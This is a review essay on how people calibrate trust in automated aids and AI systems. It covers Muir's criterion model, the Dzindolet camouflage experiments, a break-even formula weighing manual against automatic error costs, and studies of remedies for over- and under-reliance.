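People can misjudge both their own ability and the machine's. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to overrate themselves, but found that people also start with a very high opinion of machines. Students who were about to search 200 photographs for a camouflaged soldier predicted that an automated aid would get 93 per cent right. Those who were to receive a previous participant's answers predicted that 77 per cent would be right. Lee and See report a clearer case of overconfidence, in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

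But a comparison of ability can't explain everything people did in the photograph task. In one version, students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to count their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen photographs, and earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Of those who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81 per cent still chose their own answers.

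Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment explained that they didn't trust the aid as much as themselves. They may have disbelieved the results or expected to improve. Others wanted to earn the reward by their own work, which one wrote seemed "more 'fair'". These students could have known the aid was better and still turned it down, so we can't tell from their choice how competent they thought it was.

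A personal criterion explains the 81 per cent no better. A student who rejected the aid as too inaccurate was relying instead on their own judgement, which was even less accurate. The criterion could explain that choice only if students applied it only to machines.

Dzindolet and colleagues also found that students who saw an aid's answer before giving their own relied no more on an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time than on one that was right 60 per cent of the time. Anyone whose minimum acceptable accuracy fell between those figures, or whose trust varied by degrees, should have relied more on the more accurate aid. The comparison account can explain the result only if most students put their own accuracy outside that range, and the framework gives no independent reason to think they did. The students may not have known how accurate the aid was, because the researchers told them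 early on and did not remind them.

### What an error costs

Someone who knows a machine is better at a job than they are may still have good reason to do it by hand if the machine's errors are more harmful than their own. A short calculation shows how competent the machine has to be to justify using it.

- *m* is the person's success rate by hand.
- *c* is the machine's success rate.
- *Lm* is the cost of a manual error.
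- *La* is the cost of an automatic error.

By hand, the person makes an error in a share 1 − *m* of tasks, so the average cost of a task is (1 − *m*)*Lm*. With the machine, it is (1 − *c*)*La*. The machine is the better choice when:

(1 − *c*)*La* < (1 − *m*)*Lm*

Dividing by *La* and rearranging gives the break-even competence, *c*\*, above which it pays to use the machine:

*c*\* = 1 − (1 − *m*)*Lm*/*La*

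If a person succeeds 80 per cent of the time by hand and both kinds of error are equally bad, *c*\* is 1 − 0.2, or 0.80, so the machine only has to be better than the person. Comparing the machine with oneself is therefore the special case in which the errors are equally bad. If an automatic error is three times as bad as a manual one, *c*\* is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93.

An automatic error could do more harm than a manual one because the operator notices it later. Someone who sets a pump's rate by hand is watching the flow and can correct a mistake at once, but a controller's error may continue until the operator next looks at the display.

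Operators A, B and C all correctly believed that their machine was right 90 per cent of the time, but A required 80 per cent, B 88 per cent and C 97 per cent. Suppose each operator succeeds 80 per cent of the time when working by hand.

| Operator | Requires | Verdict | Equal costs (break-even 80%) | Automatic errors cost three times as much (break-even 93%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Accepts | Right choice | Wrong choice |
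| B | 88% | Accepts | Right choice | Wrong choice |
| C | 97% | Rejects | Wrong choice | Right choice |

If each manual error counts as one unit of loss, doing a hundred tasks by hand loses 20 units. The machine makes 10 errors in a hundred tasks, which lose 10 units if they are as serious as manual errors and 30 if they are three times as serious. So C loses 10 units more than necessary by rejecting the machine in the first case, and A and B each lose 10 more than necessary by accepting it in the second.

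If people adjust their standard to the stakes, all three operators should accept the machine when costs are equal and reject it when its errors become three times as costly. If each operator has a fixed criterion, their verdicts will not change.

The formula could also explain why their criteria differ. C's 97 per cent is the right standard for someone who succeeds 97 per cent of the time by hand, if automatic and manual errors are equally serious. It is also right for someone who succeeds 80 per cent of the time by hand but for whom an automatic error is nearly seven times as serious as a manual one. A difference that looks like a personal trait may therefore come from differences in skill or in the consequences of errors that the researcher hasn't measured.

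In the formula, the break-even competence depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. If a job becomes more dangerous and both kinds of error become ten times as bad, the break-even competence stays the same. Evidence that people rely less on machines when the stakes are high therefore doesn't show that they follow the formula.

The *Guidelines* describe two relevant experiments. In one, Riley found that people took longer to switch automation back on after a failure when the risk was high. They may have required the machine to be more competent or wanted more evidence that it was working again, which is sensible when a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

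In a small simulation of air traffic control by Masalonis and colleagues, trust in an aid fell further when it missed a conflict between aircraft than when it gave a false alarm. The researchers attributed this to the more serious consequences of a miss. This suggests that the seriousness of an error can affect ratings of trust, even though a miss and a false alarm each count as one mistake. The 2025 paper *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* places the effect of stakes between trust and behaviour, so that someone may trust a system highly and still do a risky task themselves. Stakes could affect both how much people trust a system and whether they act on that trust.

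Dzindolet and colleagues predict that large rewards and penalties make people put more effort into a task and rely less on automation. They mention interviews with soldiers who turned off their automated systems in the Gulf War. But they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have made students in their own experiments less likely to reject a superior aid, which seems to conflict with the first prediction. Those experiments didn't vary the rewards or penalties, so they can't show which prediction is right.

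Organizations already set standards according to how serious a failure would be. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, note that the acceptable risk of failure may differ between two space missions. They suggest that designers could offer several modes with different safety margins, or test a system more rigorously for the mission where less risk is acceptable. The standard here depends on the mission, so an operator who moved from one to the other would have to change theirs.

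### Differences that remain

People may still differ when their skill and the stakes are the same. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley say that trust, mental workload and risk influence how people use automation, but conclude that large individual differences make its use hard to predict.

One proposed difference between people is the perfect automation schema, a set of beliefs about how well automation ought to perform. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes it as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought one mistake by an automated system would probably lead pilots to turn it off and lose its benefits.

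Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire to measure two parts of the schema: high expectations of automation, and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work. In two studies, people answered the questionnaire, used imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted the aids.

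The two parts were only weakly related. All-or-none thinking predicted how far trust fell after an aid made errors, but high expectations did not. This supports Muir's distinction between an estimate and a criterion. High expectations are an estimate of how well machines will perform, whereas all-or-none thinking is closer to a criterion, because people who think this way treat even a rare error as disqualifying.

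It also suggests that people may differ in whether their trust has a cut-off. All-or-none thinkers may have one close to 100 per cent, while other people's trust falls a little with each error, so an average across the two groups would not describe either.

The evidence for the schema is mixed. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research contradicts it. In their own simulated X-ray task, they told some participants that their support came from AI, others from an expert and others from a novice. Separating experts from novices is useful because Dzindolet and colleagues' students compared a machine with a previous participant, presumably a novice. Those students may have expected more of machines than of people in general, or only more than of beginners.

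*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* makes personal standards central to its Trustworthiness Assessment Model. In the model, these standards are like a list of requirements. Someone deciding whether to trust a system looks for evidence on each requirement, then ticks it, crosses it out or leaves it blank if they are unsure. A person who cares about privacy may read the terms of service, while another accepts them unread. Standards therefore influence what evidence people look for as well as how they judge it. Muir's criterion compares a minimum with an estimate but doesn't account for how sure the person is of that estimate, so it has no equivalent of leaving a requirement blank.

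In the model, a person's standard can also depend on their own skill. In one example, a novice would trust a medical system that is 85 per cent accurate, while an expert would require 95 per cent, because each asks whether the system would do better than they would. The novice's standard may rise with practice. On this view, comparing a system with oneself is one way to set a personal criterion, rather than an alternative to having one.

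People with the same standard can judge a system differently without anyone being mistaken. Two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, might both require a system to identify skin cancer correctly 90 per cent of the time. If it is 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent accurate on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the first patient. To a researcher who used only the system's average accuracy, the second patient would seem to have a stricter criterion.

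The model defines a system's actual trustworthiness by how well the system meets the standards of the person judging it. This has the odd consequence that people can make a system more trustworthy by demanding less of it. If operator C lowered the requirement from 97 to 85 per cent, the machine would become trustworthy for C even though it made as many errors as before. It is clearer to say that only C's standard has changed.

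The model is a theory that the paper doesn't test. The model explains why standards might differ but doesn't show that people have a stable minimum.

### Measuring a criterion directly

An experiment could ask people for the lowest success rate they would accept from a machine and give them a reason to answer honestly. Participants would first practise the task by hand until their own success rate was steady at about 80 per cent, then estimate how often they succeeded. Their estimate matters because someone who wrongly believes they succeed 90 per cent of the time will compare the machine with 90 per cent rather than 80.

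The researcher would then ask for the lowest success rate at which the participant would hand over the next 50 tasks. A computer would pick a machine's success rate at random from a range. If the rate met the participant's minimum, the machine would do the tasks. Otherwise, the participant would do them by hand. The participant would lose money for every error.

Exaggerating would cost the participant money. Suppose someone would accept a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time but asks for 95, and the computer picks one that is right 90 per cent of the time. They would have to do the 50 tasks by hand and would make about ten errors, whereas the machine would have made about five.

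Participants would answer once with equal penalties for manual and automatic errors, and again with automatic errors penalised three times as heavily as manual ones. People who follow the break-even rule and know their own success rate would ask for about 80 per cent and then about 93. Those who only compare the machine with themselves would ask for 80 both times. Someone with a fixed criterion might ask for 88 both times.

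Asking people for a minimum assumes that they have one. To test this, the researcher would also need to offer each participant many machines in random order, stating how many of its last 100 tasks each had completed successfully. Someone with a sharp cut-off at 88 successes would refuse nearly every machine with 84 and accept nearly every one with 92. Someone without a cut-off might accept 40 per cent of the machines with 84 successes and 60 per cent of those with 92. The researcher would state each machine's record because participants who had to learn its accuracy by watching it could form different estimates by chance.

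These choices would show the minimum a person requires to use a machine, which may differ from the minimum for calling it trustworthy. The researcher should therefore ask separately, with no money at stake, whether the person considers the machine trustworthy. Repeating the experiment a month later, and with a different task, would show whether each person's minimum was stable. If two people believed they were equally skilled and faced the same penalties, but one consistently required 88 per cent and the other 97, that would be good evidence for the personal difference that Muir proposed.

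## Correcting trust that is too high or too low

Muir's 1987 paper was meant to help designers whose users trusted a decision aid too much or too little. It makes four recommendations. Three address different parts of the model, one part each, and the fourth is about choosing among them.

| Recommendation | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Improve the user's ability to perceive trustworthiness | The estimate of the machine's competence |
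| Modify the user's criterion | The minimum that the user compares with the estimate |
| Improve the user's ability to allocate tasks | The step from trusting the machine to relying on it |
| Find and treat the source of poor calibration | Whichever of these has gone wrong |

In Ingram's account, improving perception means training users in how the system works and making its decisions easier to interpret. Improving allocation means giving the human clearly greater authority over decisions about the task. Treating the source of poor calibration means using training to correct a user's particular false beliefs.

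### Why the diagnosis comes first

Operators C and D both reject a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time. D believes it is right only 75 per cent of the time, so showing D its record would persuade D to accept it. The record would not change C's mind, because C already knows it and requires a machine to be right 97 per cent of the time.

The wrong remedy can also appear to work. Suppose a manager persuades D to require 75 per cent accuracy instead of 80. D accepts the machine, and the manager considers the problem solved. But D still underrates the machine and now has a lower standard too. If D later learns to judge machines accurately, D will accept one that is right only 76 per cent of the time, which the old standard would have ruled out.

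Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) describe three possible sources of error in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*. Operators may not realize that they can choose between automatic and manual control, they may misjudge how useful either option is, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. D misjudges the machine, while C might be misjudging manual control, since someone who believes they succeed 97 per cent of the time by hand could reasonably demand the same of a machine. If C's real success rate is 80 per cent, C needs to see their own record rather than the machine's.

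Showing people how accurate an aid is may not be enough to make them rely on it. In Dzindolet's photograph task, some students turned down an aid that had far outperformed them because they wanted to earn the reward by their own work.

In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers on correcting trust. They distinguish static remedies, which give everyone the same information, from adaptive ones, in which the system is meant to detect that a user is relying on it too much or too little and respond. But a system that observes only what people do would treat C and D alike, because both reject its answers. To tell them apart, it would have to ask them why.

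### Telling users how good the machine is

Information can improve people's estimates of a system's reliability without much changing how they use it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, who gave users information about an expert system. Users' confidence in the system came to match its reliability better, but they were hardly more willing to take its advice. Muir's model predicts this result if the users were like C. But it would also occur if they had more confidence in their own judgement than in the system's, so it shows only that poor estimates were not the sole reason for their reluctance.

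The same review describes a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues of an aid for identifying targets in combat. Participants who did not know how reliable the aid was trusted and relied on it less than those who did. The review presents this as a sign of appropriate reliance. But the informed participants' greater reliance is an improvement only if the uninformed participants relied on the aid too little, which a difference between the groups can't establish.

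Outcomes such as accidents are more informative than overall ratings of trust. Wischnewski and colleagues report a study by Khastgir and colleagues in which people learned what an automated vehicle could and could not do. Their trust rose whether the vehicle was highly capable or not, and those with the less capable vehicle had fewer accidents. Higher trust in a less capable vehicle can be well calibrated, because a driver who knows that the vehicle can't cope with snow can trust it fully on a dry road and take over when snow starts to fall. An overall rating of trust would not show that the driver had learned this.

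Giving people more information about a system does not always help. Wischnewski and colleagues cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people became worse at detecting and correcting a system's mistakes when they could see more of how it worked, possibly because they had too much to take in. Ingram ran two experiments with image-recognition software, adding displays of the system's confidence and, in the second, a map of the parts of the image that had influenced its decision. The results for trust were inconclusive. People said they understood the system better with the map, but people can feel they understand a system and still misjudge how often it is right.

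### Explaining when and why a machine errs

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran the best-known experiments on explaining an aid's errors to its users, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance.

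The explanation raised people's trust in the aid even when the aid was unreliable. It therefore helped people who would otherwise have trusted a reliable aid too little, but it harmed people with an unreliable aid by leading them to trust it more than they should have.

Suppose one aid is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and both fail because they mistake shadows for people. This explanation is true of both aids and makes their errors easier to understand, but it does not include how often shadows occur or how often they cause an error. Anyone who becomes more forgiving after hearing it will therefore forgive both aids.

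Telling people when an aid is likely to err can be more useful. The *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describe earlier experiments in which Dzindolet's group told students the conditions in which an aid was likely to make mistakes, and the students then did the task better. The *Guidelines* conclude that designers who want people to rely on a system should make sure users understand when it is likely to be wrong.

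This kind of information could help even C. Suppose that 80 of every 100 pictures are clear and 20 contain shadows, and that the aid is right on 98 per cent of the clear pictures and 58 per cent of the shadowy ones. Its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent:

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90

With this information, C can judge the aid separately on the clear pictures and on the rest. C can accept its answers for the clear pictures, where it meets the 97 per cent requirement, and check the others. C's criterion and overall estimate stay the same.

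### Dividing the work

C's new arrangement is an example of better task allocation. To judge whether people allocate tasks well, a researcher needs to know the best allocation. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which people searched a set of images for dangerous vehicles and could hand images over to an aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers knew the aid's reliability, so they could calculate the ideal number of images to hand over. They could then count handing over 18 images as too much trust and 10 as too little.

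Someone may hand too many images over to the aid because they want less work, not because they trust it too much. In that case, showing them the aid's errors would not correct the problem, but a larger penalty for mistakes might.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's can reduce excessive reliance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite research in which this reduced over-reliance and sometimes improved the joint performance of person and machine. It seems a poor remedy for people who rely on a machine too little, since committing to an answer may make them more attached to their own answer.

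Muir's advice to give the human more authority also has limits. The *Guidelines* report an argument by Toshiyuki Inagaki, who has worked with Moray, that in some emergencies people have no time to revise their trust or make a decision, so the automation must have the authority to act. A driver half a second from a collision can't stop to decide whether to trust the brakes, so the division of authority has to be settled in advance, when there is time to examine the automation's record.

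### Calibrating trust in an AI system

The most detailed recent test is Ventura and colleagues' experiment with an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Their 418 British participants, who were not medical experts, each judged 15 cases. For each, they saw the image, a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy.

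Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth had both kinds of example and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and each of six measures of the system's performance. For trust in individual cases, the group that saw examples and a warning about the system's limitations differed significantly from the group that saw no examples on three of the six measures. Ratings of the system as a whole showed no reliable effect. A third group, which saw the same kinds of example without the warning, did not differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers conclude that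 disclosing limitations can affect calibration, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the warning, because the group that received it had also seen examples.

The cases participants saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. On average, the set of 15 cases a participant received accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust from case to case, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

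Part of that 31 per cent may come from how calibration was measured. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70 whatever they see. Participants who saw the system classify 70 per cent of their cases correctly would appear perfectly calibrated, and those who saw it classify 50 per cent correctly would be 20 points out. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed anything about the cases. The trust ratings are better evidence of what participants noticed, and the set of cases explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in those.

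Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew which predictions were right. Yu and colleagues' glass inspectors, who learned the correct answer after every glass, had ranked seven monitors correctly within five glasses. But someone who asks an AI system about a mole may not find out for months whether the answer was correct, so we can't expect experience alone to correct their trust.

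The experiment also shows that C and D would be hard to diagnose from ordinary ratings, because participants' ratings of trust and of probable accuracy had a correlation of 0.87. If people answer a question about trust mainly by reporting how accurate they think a system is, C will rate the machine highly and then refuse to use it. A researcher has to ask people separately what accuracy they would accept.

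According to Wischnewski and colleagues, studies of calibration most often test whether people trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. People can pass this test and still misjudge how reliable each system is. Suppose they believe that one system is right 95 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent, when the true figures are 90 and 60. They have ranked the systems correctly, but they overrate the worse one by 25 points. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, so there is little evidence about whether a remedy lasts once people use a system every day for their own purposes.

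### Is it right to change someone's criterion?

Muir's advice to modify the criterion could amount to talking someone into accepting a poor machine. Persuading people to require less of a machine makes it acceptable to them without improving it. Those who persuade them may also have an interest in the result, because they sell the machine or have already paid for it.

Wischnewski and colleagues found only two medical papers that met their requirements for research on trust calibration. In many other health care studies, researchers tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. Wischnewski and colleagues also warn that a good reputation or a humanlike appearance can increase trust without affecting reliability, and that people could misuse such cues to make unreliable systems seem reliable.

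Muir's defenders can reply that a criterion may be too lax as well as too strict. If operator A succeeds 80 per cent of the time by hand and requires only the same success rate from the machine, the criterion is too lax when the machine's errors do three times as much damage as A's. Modifying A's criterion would then mean persuading A to reject the machine.

This reply works only if there is a standard for "too strict" and "too lax" that doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the machine accepted. The break-even rule provides one, because it depends on how well the person does the job by hand and how serious each kind of error is. A manager who uses it to lower C's criterion must also be willing to use it to raise A's. The manager should also calculate the figure before knowing which machines would pass, since it is easy to find reasons for a figure of 89 per cent when the machine on offer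 achieves 90.

The losses counted must include those that fall on other people. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and an uncaught error wastes five minutes of the operators' time. If nothing else matters, they should accept unchecked answers from any machine that is right more than 80 per cent of the time, and C's standard of 97 per cent is far too strict. But if a customer also loses 28 minutes to each error, the total loss is 33 minutes and the break-even accuracy is 97 per cent. C's standard is then correct, and a manager who counted only the operators' time would have been wrong to persuade C to lower it.

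The rule also suggests an honest way to change a criterion by correcting the beliefs behind it. C may overestimate the cost of errors or the quality of C's own work. Showing C the real figures gives C a reason to require less that C can check. Advertising the machine's friendly voice does not. If C accepts all the figures and still wants 97 per cent, and only C bears the cost of the extra checking, there is no mistake to correct.

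When an operator rejects a machine because it falls below a sound standard, the operator's trust doesn't need correcting, and the designer should improve the machine. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, criticize the amount of research devoted to calibrating people's trust.
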